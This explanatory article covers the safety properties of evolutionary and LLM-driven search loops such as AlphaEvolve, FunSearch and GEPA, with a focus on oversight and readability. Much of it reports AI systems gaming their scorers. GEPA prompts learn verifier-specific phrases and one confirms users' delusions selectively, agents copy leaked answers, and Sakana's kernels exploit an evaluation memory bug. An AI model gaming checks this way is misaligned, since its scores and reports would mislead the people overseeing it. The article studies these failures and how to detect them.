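# Safety properties of evolutionary and population-based search in AI development

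## What variation-and-selection loops are and where they are used

A variation-and-selection loop is a procedure that repeatedly makes variants of some candidates, scores them, and keeps a few as the basis for the next variants. It loosely follows natural selection, and researchers also call it evolutionary or population-based search. A candidate can be a computer program, a prompt for a language model, a set of model weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts), or the code of an AI agent. For decades the variants came from random changes, but large language models now write many of them. Google applies such a loop to the chips and software it uses to train its own models.

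### The loop in five steps

An engineer starts the loop with a first candidate, the seed. A proposer makes new candidates from old ones. It can be a few lines of code that make random changes, or a language model instructed to improve what it receives. The scorer, usually a program and sometimes another model, gives each new candidate a number. The loop uses these scores to select the population, the current set of candidates from which the next round will descend. It also stores what it has tried in an archive, so that later rounds can return to an older candidate and people can trace a candidate's lineage, the chain of ancestors back to the seed. Research papers often call the proposer a "mutation operator" and the scorer an "evaluator", "verifier" or "fitness function".

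```
population = [seed]                                # start
archive    = [(seed, score(seed))]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    children   = propose(population)               # propose
    results    = [(c, score(c)) for c in children] # score
    population = best k of population + children   # select
    archive    = archive + results                 # store
return the highest-scoring candidate in the archive
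```

A small case can be run by hand. The task is to shorten a program that sorts three numbers, written in a language with only two instructions. Instruction A compares the first and second numbers and swaps them if the first is larger. Instruction B does the same with the second and third. The seed is the program ABABA, which works but is longer than necessary. The scorer runs each candidate on all six orderings of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. A candidate that leaves any of them unsorted gets 0, and every other candidate gets 10 minus its number of instructions, so the seed gets 5. The proposer makes one random edit at a time, deleting or replacing an instruction, and the loop keeps the best two candidates after each round.

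| Round | Candidate | Parent and edit | Sorts all six? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ABABA | seed | yes | 5 |
| 1 | ABAB | ABABA, fifth instruction deleted | yes | 6 |
| 1 | ABBA | ABABA, third instruction deleted | yes | 6 |
| 1 | ABAAA | ABABA, fourth instruction replaced | yes | 5 |
| 2 | ABA | ABAB, fourth instruction deleted | yes | 7 |
| 2 | ABB | ABAB, third instruction deleted | no | 0 |
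| 2 | BBA | ABBA, first instruction deleted | no | 0 |

After the first round, the loop keeps ABAB and ABBA and drops the seed from the population, though the seed stays in the archive. In the second round, two of the three children fail. ABB, for instance, turns 2, 3, 1 into 2, 1, 3. The third child, ABA, sorts all six orderings in three instructions. No shorter program can do this, because two comparisons have at most four combinations of outcomes, too few to distinguish six orderings. The loop has no test for that, so it would keep generating programs until its budget ran out.

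The proposer in this example had no information about sorting, so all the search's information about the task came from the scorer. The loop also relied on inheritance: it reached ABA because the second edit built on the first. A simpler method, best-of-n, draws n candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score. With single edits to ABABA, best-of-n could never have produced a program shorter than four instructions, however large n was, because ABA is two edits away.

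### What such loops can change

A loop over programs edits source code and scores the results of running it. A loop over prompts rewrites the instructions given to a language model and scores the model's answers, without changing the model. Evolution strategies, one method for searching over model weights, add random noise to all of a model's weights, score the noisy copies and move towards the better ones. Population-based training searches over training settings, such as the size of each learning step. It trains many models at once, replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones and mutates their settings. A loop over agent code edits the harness, the code around a language model that makes it an agent, including its prompts, tools, memory and search procedure. Open-ended archives keep candidates because they differ from those already stored, so the search does not need a fixed goal.

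In the 1960s, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in Berlin improved engineering designs by random variation and testing, a method they called evolution strategies. John Holland at the University of Michigan developed genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine strings of symbols, and set out their theory in a 1975 book. In the early 1990s, John Koza extended the approach to whole programs under the name genetic programming. However, random edits to code usually break it, as two of the seven programs above illustrate even in a language with two instructions. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, used a language model to propose changes instead. It found new constructions for the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose on a grid with no three in a line. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes FunSearch's successor, also called AlphaEvolve, which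 extended the method from single functions to entire codebases.

### Use in production

AlphaEvolve is a loop in which Google's Gemini language models write the variants, and automated evaluators run and score them. Google was already using results from AlphaEvolve when it announced the system in May 2025. One was a scheduling rule for Borg, the software that distributes work across Google's data centres. Google DeepMind reported that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google built the change into a forthcoming version of its AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), subject to checks that the circuit still worked correctly.

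The result most directly relevant to AI development is that AlphaEvolve slightly sped up the training of Gemini, the model it uses to propose code changes. It found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into pieces, which sped up that piece of code by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that this code took up only about a twentieth of the training time. The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind estimated that such work took weeks of expert effort before AlphaEvolve and takes days of automated experiments with it.

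A year later, the company described the system as a core part of its infrastructure. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system is regularly used in designing the next TPUs and that it took two days to find new rules for deciding what a cache should discard, when earlier work had taken people months. AlphaEvolve also reduced the surplus data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%, and it contributed to compiler changes that reduce the storage software takes up by nearly 9%. The same post lists "critical safety mitigations for frontier AI models" among AlphaEvolve's applications, but doesn't specify which mitigations or how the scorer measured safety.

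*AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview for outside customers in December 2025. *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) reports that the service became available to all Google Cloud customers on 9 July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), published the same day, explains how the work is divided. The customer provides a seed program, marks the parts that the search may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a script that compiles, tests and scores each candidate. The evaluator can run anywhere. The customer's software fetches candidates from Google, scores them and sends the scores back. Google supplies the system that proposes candidates, and the quality of the scoring depends on each customer's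 engineers.

Some customers' accounts in that notice illustrate the scale of these searches and how candidates are scored. Klarna, a payments company, ran the search on one of its largest training pipelines for three weeks. The system went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs and doubled the pipeline's throughput. The retailer Coolblue used it on a 28-day demand forecast and reported an error more than 5% lower after some 200 iterations. Its score combined accuracy over the first seven days with accuracy over all 28, and added a strict penalty for forecasting too little, since empty shelves cost the company more than the error figure alone would show. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the loop compiled and ran candidates directly on the Frontier supercomputer and checked each against rules for numerical accuracy.

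These are testimonials in a product announcement, and they compare the evolved program with whatever the customer had before. They do not show how much of the gain came from selection, or whether best-of-n with the same model and the same number of attempts would have done as well. InfoQ's (2026) coverage of the release includes a comment that credits nearly all such published results to very well designed environments for the model and the search. The testimonials are still good enough evidence that variation-and-selection loops are used on commercial systems. Google also offers an add-on that lets coding agents such as Claude Code work with AlphaEvolve. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes a prototype for scientists, built partly on AlphaEvolve, that generates and scores thousands of code variants.

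On 19 November 2026, Google DeepMind's podcast released an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the company. The episode notes list recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's gains increase its capacity to make further gains, as one of the topics (Moon FM, 2026). *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the interview that agents now control part of the lab's computing budget and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini. According to the same account, Kavukcuoglu said that training does not reward the agents' written reasoning, so that people can read in it what an agent intends before it acts. He also said that full recursive self-improvement was still far away. The account does not specify how much computing power the agents control, which experiments they may run or who has to approve them.

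Ten days later the *Financial Times* published an interview in which, according to the newspaper's summary, Kavukcuoglu counted recursive self-improvement as a major reason for the quick succession of Gemini 4 models. Faisal points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) that the phrase is the newspaper's and that the interview doesn't quantify the contribution. In an interview with Axios in May (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026), Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, had used the milder term "soft self-improvement" to mean coding agents that make engineers more productive.

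The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives figures for that milder kind, which it attributes to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026): the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, and about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. None of these reports describes the agents choosing experiments by variation and selection. The agents may well do so in part, but the November statements are evidence only of automated research at Google DeepMind. The evidence of evolutionary search there comes only from the AlphaEvolve reports.

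Wen (2026) argues in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursive improvement, and that existing studies show the improvement process itself getting better only in limited settings. By that standard, AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is optimisation. It would count as recursive improvement only if the faster training produced a Gemini that proposes better programs, and neither of Google DeepMind's two posts on AlphaEvolve reports a measurement of that.

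### Gradient training and the question of safety

Most AI models get their abilities from a different procedure. Gradient training changes a model's weights in the direction that calculus says will improve some quantity. In supervised learning that quantity is a loss, a measure of how far the model's output is from a known right answer, such as the actual next word in a text. If θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for a small step size, each step is

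```
θ  ←  θ − η ∇L(θ)
```

where ∇L(θ), the gradient, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises. For this to work the loss must be differentiable: a slight change in a weight has to change the loss slightly. "Does the program pass its tests?" is no use as a loss of this kind, because the answer jumps between yes and no and has no slope.

Reinforcement learning by policy gradient gets round the difficulty. The model produces an output y with probability p(y), which depends on the weights, and a scorer gives the output a score R(y), which does not. Training tries to raise the average score J:

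```
J(θ)   =  Σ p(y) R(y)
∇J(θ)  =  Σ R(y) ∇p(y)  =  Σ p(y) R(y) ∇log p(y)
```

The last expression is again an average over the model's own outputs, so the trainer can estimate it by sampling outputs from the model. The update for each output changes the weights to make that output more probable, in proportion to its score. The trainer differentiates the model's probabilities but not the score, so the score can be any number, such as the result of a test suite.

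Like reinforcement learning, a variation-and-selection loop needs only a score as feedback. The usual contrast between gradient training's smooth signal and evolution's score therefore applies to supervised learning but not to reinforcement learning. The two score-based methods differ in what they change. A policy gradient needs a model whose output probabilities it can differentiate, and it changes the model's weights, which may affect behaviour on other tasks as well. A loop can work on anything that a proposer can vary, including ordinary code, and its output is the winning candidate.

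Both methods are open to specification gaming, which means scoring well without doing what the designers intended. Many papers call this reward hacking. In the sorting example, suppose the engineer had tested only the four orderings in which the smallest number does not come last. The program AB sorts all four, so it would score 8 and displace ABA, though it fails on the other two orderings. The 8 is a proxy score, the number that the loop optimises. The true objective is a short program that sorts any three numbers. InfoQ describes an industrial version of this problem, in which fast code is wrong in ways the tests do not catch. A model that learned to write sorting programs by policy gradient with the same faulty scorer would also come to favour AB once it had found it. In either case, running the finished program on the two missing orderings would expose the fault. This is a held-out test,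 an evaluation that neither the proposer nor the candidates have access to during the search.

Oversight, the other concern, means that people can find out what a system under development does, judge whether it should do that, and stop or reverse it in time. Reports from industry describe features of evolutionary search that make oversight easier and others that make it harder. Google DeepMind considers it an advantage that the Borg rule is human-readable code, which engineers can interpret, debug and predict. They cannot read a change to a model's weights in this way. The director of engineering at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, told Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius that engineers there still own "the benchmark, review, and release decision". But engineers who read only the winning program have not followed the search that produced it, and few teams will read 300 programs a day. Engineers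 also may not understand a design they can read. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the silicon. Approval of such a design has to depend more on verification than on an engineer's sense of why it works, and is only as good as the verification.

Selection can replace gradient training, as evolution strategies can, or surround it, as in AlphaEvolve, where a gradient-trained model proposes programs. The question is whether either use changes the risk of specification gaming or lost oversight. Selection and gradient training can both run on the same bare score, so gaming is unlikely to be unique to either. They may still differ in how often they would produce a program like AB and in how likely people would be to notice.

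## How new candidates are proposed

In the sorting example, the proposer deleted and replaced instructions at random. Engineers who wanted better edits had to write the editing rules by hand. Google DeepMind's white paper on AlphaEvolve notes that these rules are hard to design and may miss important properties of the problem. A language model makes them unnecessary. It reads the parent program, the parent's scores and a description of the task before it writes a change. Given ABABA and asked for something shorter, a current model would probably write ABA on its first attempt, because its training data contained many sorting programs. The proposer then supplies much of the search's information about the task, which previously came only from the scorer.

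### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), has a language model write a single function inside a fixed program. For the cap set problem, the fixed part starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. The model writes the function that computes the priorities, starting from a seed version that gives every point the same priority. Each prompt contains two earlier versions of the function, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the header of a third version for the model to complete.

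FunSearch discards programs that crash, run out of time or give invalid output. It stores the rest in separate subpopulations called islands and draws parents from one island at a time, favoring short, high-scoring programs. Periodically, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a good program from a surviving island. This prevents one early success from taking over the whole population. The published results took on the order of a million samples from the model.

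AlphaEvolve gives the model far more to read and to change. Comments in the seed program mark the start and end of each editable block, and the scorer can return several numbers instead of one. Each round, AlphaEvolve draws one parent program to improve from its database, along with some other past candidates as inspiration. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and output, and any background the engineer has provided, such as equations or research papers. The prompt can also include model-written instructions, which evolve in a separate database. This is a mild form of self-rewriting, which some agents do much more extensively.

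The model outputs a diff, which lists passages to find in the parent program and the text to replace them with. In the white paper's example, the parent trains an image classifier. The model first explains that the network is too small, then replaces its three main blocks with six and swaps the optimiser for a variant that discourages large weights. For short programs, the model can rewrite the whole file instead. The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones.

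AlphaEvolve scores the new program in stages. A small trial catches faulty code, and only candidates that do well enough go on to harder tests that take more computation. A separate model can grade qualities that are difficult to express in code, such as simplicity. AlphaEvolve then stores the program and its scores in the database. So that later prompts can draw on different approaches, the database combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each kind instead of only the best overall.

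| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it edits | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Scoring one candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on AI chips |
| Samples needed | millions | thousands |
| Contents of the prompt | earlier candidates | earlier candidates, scores, output and background |
| Objective | one score | one or several scores |
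| Effect of a larger model | none | better results |

According to the last row, AlphaEvolve's abilities depend on which language model proposes the candidates, and its faults presumably do too. FunSearch depended much less on which model it used.

### Prompt evolution with GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar loop to prompts without changing the model's weights. Each round runs one prompt on a few tasks and records the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any messages from the scorer, such as compiler errors. A model uses this record and the scores to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, it joins the pool and GEPA scores it on a validation set.

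GEPA builds new prompts from those that have the top score on at least one validation task. It drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every task, then picks among the rest with probability proportional to the number of tasks where they have the top score. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule gained 12.4 points over the seed prompts, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the prompt with the best average. Across six benchmarks, GEPA scored 54.9 points on average with about 4,000 runs per benchmark, while a policy-gradient method scored 48.9 with 24,000. The policy-gradient method scored higher on competition mathematics, 38 points to 32.

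### What changes when the proposer can read

A blind proposer can find a flaw in the scorer only by chance. A language model that sees the scorer's code or messages can work out what earns points, and GEPA passes it those messages by design. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) documents this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. GEPA expanded a prompt from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, and the added text included lessons for specific tasks, identified by name. One lesson gave the exact folder path and web status code that the verifier requires. Another listed phrases, such as "SAMPLING FOR MODEL", that the verifier checks for in a statistics package's output. Running the package prints those phrases, so an agent that knows them may still do the work. But it could also print them without sampling, and the lesson is of little use on a task with a different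 verifier.

The proposer can also pass ideas on through the text of a candidate. In AlphaEvolve's search for faster matrix multiplication, the model added a step that randomly replaced some values, and wrote in a comment that this "encourages exploration". When such a program becomes a parent, the next prompt contains the comment as well as the code. The comment helps reviewers understand why a line is there, but a misleading comment could steer descendants even if the code beneath it does nothing, which doesn't happen with blind mutation.

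The best evidence on how ideas persist is EvoTrace, a dataset of complete search records collected by Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) for *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* It covers 121 runs of about 100 rounds each and contains 10,672 different programs. The runs used four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five language models on six mathematical tasks and ten programming contest tasks. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier. The typical gap between deleting a line and restoring it was only five rounds. In one run the model kept deleting and restoring the same cooling rate, 0.99992. Some of the repeated lines are trivial, but the share of added lines that were repeats rose over the course of 118 of the 121 runs.

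The same study took 36 programs that had set a new best score and sent the prompt behind each to a model ten more times. The model almost never reproduced the original program, but the different programs it wrote reached a median of 76% of the original score. So an engineer who deletes a candidate that games the scorer has probably not got rid of the idea, because the same model with a similar prompt is likely to produce something close to it. The engineer would have to change the scorer or the prompt, or delete the candidate's descendants too.

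Finally, a language model brings habits from its own gradient training. Pelleriti and colleagues measured one harmless habit, fiddling with numbers. On a single contest problem, retuned versions of lines the lineage had already used made up 44% of changed code lines with Gemini Flash, 26% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20% with DeepSeek's reasoning model. The DeepSeek figure fell to 2% when the model had to write whole programs instead of diffs. This is only indirect evidence about dishonest code, but it makes it plausible that a model that learned to special-case tests during reinforcement learning would also do so as a proposer. The scorer would not filter out that habit, since special-cased programs score well.

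### How far readability helps

Everything a language-model proposer produces is text that people can read, and some of it is very short. The rule that AlphaEvolve found for Borg, Google's scheduler, fits on a few lines:

```
c = processor time the job needs / processor time free on the machine
m = memory the job needs / memory free on the machine

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

Borg gives the job to the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two are smallest when c equals m, so they favour machines on which the job would use up processor time and memory at the same rate. This avoids leaving free memory that nothing can use. A reader can also see that the rule would divide by zero for a job that needs no memory. A bad rule can do limited damage, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. Google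 DeepMind chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning for this task because the rule was readable and performed better.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that one function evolved by FunSearch treated groups of coordinates symmetrically. They used this symmetry to find larger constructions than the search had found on its own.

Longer programs are harder to learn from. AlphaEvolve developed its matrix multiplication code through 15 successive mutations, which added about 150 lines and raised the number of adjustable settings from 2 to 13. The additions include three kinds of random noise, a clipping threshold that rises and falls in cycles, and a penalty for large values. An engineer can follow each of these but cannot tell from reading the code which of them produced the improvement. This matters little here because anyone can check the resulting multiplication scheme exactly.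 Without such a check, the engineer would have to remove the parts one at a time and score the program again.

Evolved programs carry parts they don't need. In one EvoTrace run, the model deleted the program's entire final phase and retuned some constants, and the score went up. A branch that the scorer's tests never trigger is more worrying. It doesn't affect the score, so selection neither removes nor checks it, and it may run for the first time after deployment. FunSearch's preference for short programs works against such leftovers, and so would AlphaEvolve's option of grading simplicity. Program growth in EvoTrace was modest. The best programs ended up about a third longer than the seed on mathematical tasks, with 70% more numerical constants, and about the same length on contest problems.

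The lineages were also short, with the median winning program six steps from the seed in mathematics and four in the contests. A reviewer can therefore learn how a winner came about by reading perhaps half a dozen diffs, and can ignore the hundred or so other programs in the run. Large industrial searches may well produce longer lineages, as the 15 mutations above suggest.

Prompts allow a more direct test, which is to check whether a prompt that causes gaming describes it openly. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) ran GEPA in three settings with deliberately exploitable scorers. One scorer rewarded the model for agreeing with the delusions of trusting users and for correcting sceptical ones. The evolved prompt instructed the model to check the user's history, then confirm the conspiracy for users who accept advice without review and debunk it for those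 who consult professionals. Across the three settings, most of the prompts that caused frequent gaming described it openly. Models that had learned to game as often through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. This comparison favours GEPA, because the researchers chose settings in which a model can game without reasoning about it. Still, when they had a model remove the passages that encouraged gaming from the prompts, gaming fell and performance on the true objective generally improved.

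The method has gaps. If the model already games the scorer without being told to, the prompt need not mention it. In a few cases, editing removed the prompt's main description of the gaming but left fragments that still caused some gaming. In two of the three settings, no evolved prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so some of what the trained models learned may be hard to put into words.

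Readable text can also have an effect that nobody would predict. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score, so that it searched for prompts that made a model do worse while still describing the task correctly. It found one that added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. On a mathematics competition, this prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%, because the model ended most of its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. A reviewer would probably have dismissed the trivia as clutter. Reading is a good way to catch a strategy that has to be spelled out to work, but reviewers need a held-out test to catch effects that depend on quirks of the model.

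### What the loop adds beyond the proposer

Letting candidates build on earlier ones seems to improve results beyond what the language model's knowledge of the task provides. When Google DeepMind gave the model the same initial program every time, so that no candidate could build on another, results were clearly worse on both tasks tried, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Results also got worse when the prompt left out background and, on matrix multiplication, when only a small model was used.

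*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares elaborate systems with two very simple ones. The first is best-of-n. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random handful of those that ran successfully, and asks for another batch. This method has inheritance but almost no selection, because any program that runs is equally likely to become a parent, whatever its score. The score is used only to choose the final winner.

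On nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with $20 to spend on each, best-of-n did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four and sequential sampling did so on six. On ten programming-contest problems, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialised system, in six, and best-of-n did so in two. In the fourth domain, designing small harnesses for answering competition mathematics questions, every search method, including best-of-n, chose harnesses that did worse on new questions than a majority vote over repeated answers, because the scores were so noisy that the methods mostly selected harnesses that had been lucky.

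Other parts of the set-up made a bigger difference. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square includes the best known result and several expert hints. It reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a bare description of the task. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, every method improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a total improvement about twenty times what search alone had achieved.

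The comparison is strongest for searches costing tens of dollars. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, and they had no access to AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve's published kissing number in 11 dimensions is 593, while none of the methods they ran exceeded 438. They reasonably attribute AlphaEvolve's edge to a probably much larger budget and more expert knowledge, but one would also expect selection to help when the budget is large.

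EvoTrace supports the same conclusion with evidence from within the runs. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical searches and tuned only their numerical constants with a standard optimiser, which called the scorer 24 times for each program. In 13 cases, this matched or beat the full run's best score. Much of the late evolution on these tasks was therefore an inefficient way to adjust constants. Structural changes were rarer and more likely to raise the score. Edits that added or removed an outside software library were the most likely to do so, although the automatic labels for that category were unreliable. Such edits deserve a reviewer's attention in any case, because a new library brings in code that neither the model nor the engineer wrote.

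Better public scores also did not always mean better programs. Programming contests have a held-out private test set. Across 30 combinations of framework and problem, the private score rose along with the public score in nine, fell in nine and did not change in twelve. On one problem, OpenEvolve's winning program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610.

If the model and the search space account for most of the gains, as these findings suggest, they probably also account for much of the gaming, because a gamed candidate is a high-scoring program that the model has to propose and the search space has to allow. A developer could then predict fairly well what a loop will do by drawing a few hundred independent candidates from the proposer and inspecting the best ones. Restricting what candidates may edit would reduce the risk more than changing the selection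 rule, and switching from evolution to best-of-n with the same model and scorer would probably not make the system much safer.

Equal scores do not imply equal rates of gaming, which weakens this argument. Some exploits may need several steps, each of which has to raise the score before the next is within reach, and inheritance and selection should matter most for these exploits. An experiment could settle the question by counting gamed candidates under best-of-n, sequential sampling and a full evolutionary loop, with the same model, scorer and budget for each.

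## How candidates exploit the scorer

Researchers have found candidates that exploit the scorer in many of the fields where they have used variation-and-selection loops. These candidates differ mainly in the weakness they exploit. Some scores leave out part of the objective, and others rely on a calculation or simulation that is wrong in places. Sometimes the candidate can access the answers, or the scoring code has a bug. A test can also differ from real use in a way that changes how candidates behave.

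### Missing requirements and numerical gaps

Many of the older cases come from loops with blind proposers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects a large number of them. One concerns GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by random edits and selection. MIT Lincoln Labs evaluated it on a buggy sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output list was in order but not whether it contained the same numbers as the input. GenProg's repaired program always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. This could not have happened in the three-number example, because the two available instructions can only swap numbers, not delete them.

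Such omissions are harder to spot when the scorer is a language model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops that ran for months on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. One model, the optimiser, rewrote the prompts, and another, the judge, scored the results. In one loop, the judge compared an agent's explanations of faulty clauses with reference explanations and gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimiser changed the prompt to make every explanation open with stock phrases full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change.

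The direction of this result is believable, but the exact figures deserve little weight. The suites that score explanations in this way have at most 19 cases each. At that size, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, while 80.0% needs a different total, such as 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. The judge therefore seems to have graded a different set of cases before and after the change. Wahi also reports pass rates from single runs, although repeating an unchanged suite typically moved the result by at most one case. In a follow-up paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi notes that these observations did not come from a controlled comparison.

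In mathematics the objective is usually exact, but the scorer may have to approximate it. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions. One of their examples is a verifier that should check a condition everywhere, such as whether a function is never negative, but checks it only at separate points. Suppose the verifier tests whole numbers only. The function

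```
f(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)
```

passes, because it is zero at 1 and 2 and positive at every other whole number. But at 1.5 it equals −0.25. A finer grid makes such holes smaller without closing them. If the verifier knows that the function's slope is never steeper than K, it can close them completely on a grid with spacing h by requiring a value of at least Kh/2 at every grid point, since no point is more than h/2 from the grid.

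AlphaEvolve also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models when the set-up used them, and on some problems the search drifted towards trivial solutions that the mathematicians did not want. They regard the design of the verifier as critical, and they added checks outside the loop. One problem asked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The mathematicians scored each construction on many large primes, so that patterns which worked for only a few primes would score badly. They then asked Deep Think, another of Google's AI systems, to prove a formula for the size of the set, and compared the formula with the computed sizes. In one instance, AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. In four and five dimensions, they had to check the proofs by hand. Checks after the search keep false solutions out of the published results, but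 they cannot stop the loop from wasting computation on them.

Physics simulators have similar numerical gaps. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated creatures that moved faster by exploiting errors in the simulator.

### Leaked answers and faulty scoring code

In some of Wahi's early runs, the agents under evaluation could read files, and their working folders still held the results of earlier evaluations. The agents opened the old results, found the expected answer for the current case and copied it. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We will output this exact string." With the files available, the agents passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis suite. Without files or tools, the same set-up passed 68.1%. Across six suites, the runs with leaked answers all scored 100%, while the clean runs ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. A leak like this also makes the loop useless, because every prompt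 gets the same perfect score and selection can't identify the better ones.

An authoring mistake in one case exposed the leak. The case required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which an agent analysing the text honestly would not do, so a perfect score meant that the agent had seen the answers.

Another of Wahi's loops evolved the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The score was the average distance between the judge's ratings and reference ratings, so lower was better. The optimiser replaced the entire rubric with the placeholder "[...Core Rubrics...]", and the judge's response contained no ratings. The scoring code could not parse the response and silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The reference ratings happened to be closer to a constant 3 than to the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the score fell from 0.96 to 0.92.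 The loop promoted the empty prompt until a person noticed. The placeholder looks like an abbreviation for text the optimiser left out, so the replacement was probably an accident that selection then rewarded.

In these cases the candidates were prompts, and the agents that used them had limited access to the scoring code. When the candidates are whole agents, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², they can have much more access.

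### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case of a flaw in the scoring code involves GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's operations on a graphics chip. Faster kernels make AI cheaper to train and run, but few engineers can write them well. On 20 February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system that evolves them. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models first translate an operation from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into CUDA, the language for programming Nvidia's chips. An evolutionary loop then tries to make the translation faster. Several models propose new kernels, and each prompt includes up to five earlier ones that passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest. The scorer compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and measures its running time.

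The company tested the system on KernelBench, a set of 250 such operations. It reported that 186 of the evolved kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch, with a median speedup of 1.52 times among those. On the project page, Lange and colleagues also claimed speedups of up to 381 times for instance normalisation and 147 times for triangular matrix multiplication. They released more than 17,000 kernels that they described as verified.

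Outsiders found the problem within days. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and noticed that they avoided the correctness check. Sakana had confirmed this by 24 February. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company acknowledged that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code". According to a news story reposted as Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, one user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a speedup.

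A bug in KernelBench's evaluation code shows how such an exploit can work. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues trained a kernel-writing model on the same benchmark and describe the bug in *Kevin* (2025). The evaluation ran the PyTorch version first and the new kernel immediately after, so the new kernel's output could land in the memory where the correct answer was still stored. A kernel that computed only part of the result would then pass, and it would be fast because it had skipped the rest. The team fixed the bug by running the new kernel first. They do not connect it with Sakana's kernels, though it fits the company's description.

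A rough calculation can catch the most extreme speed claims. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, gives the example of an operation that needs 137 billion arithmetic steps. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so any kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds is not doing all of the arithmetic.

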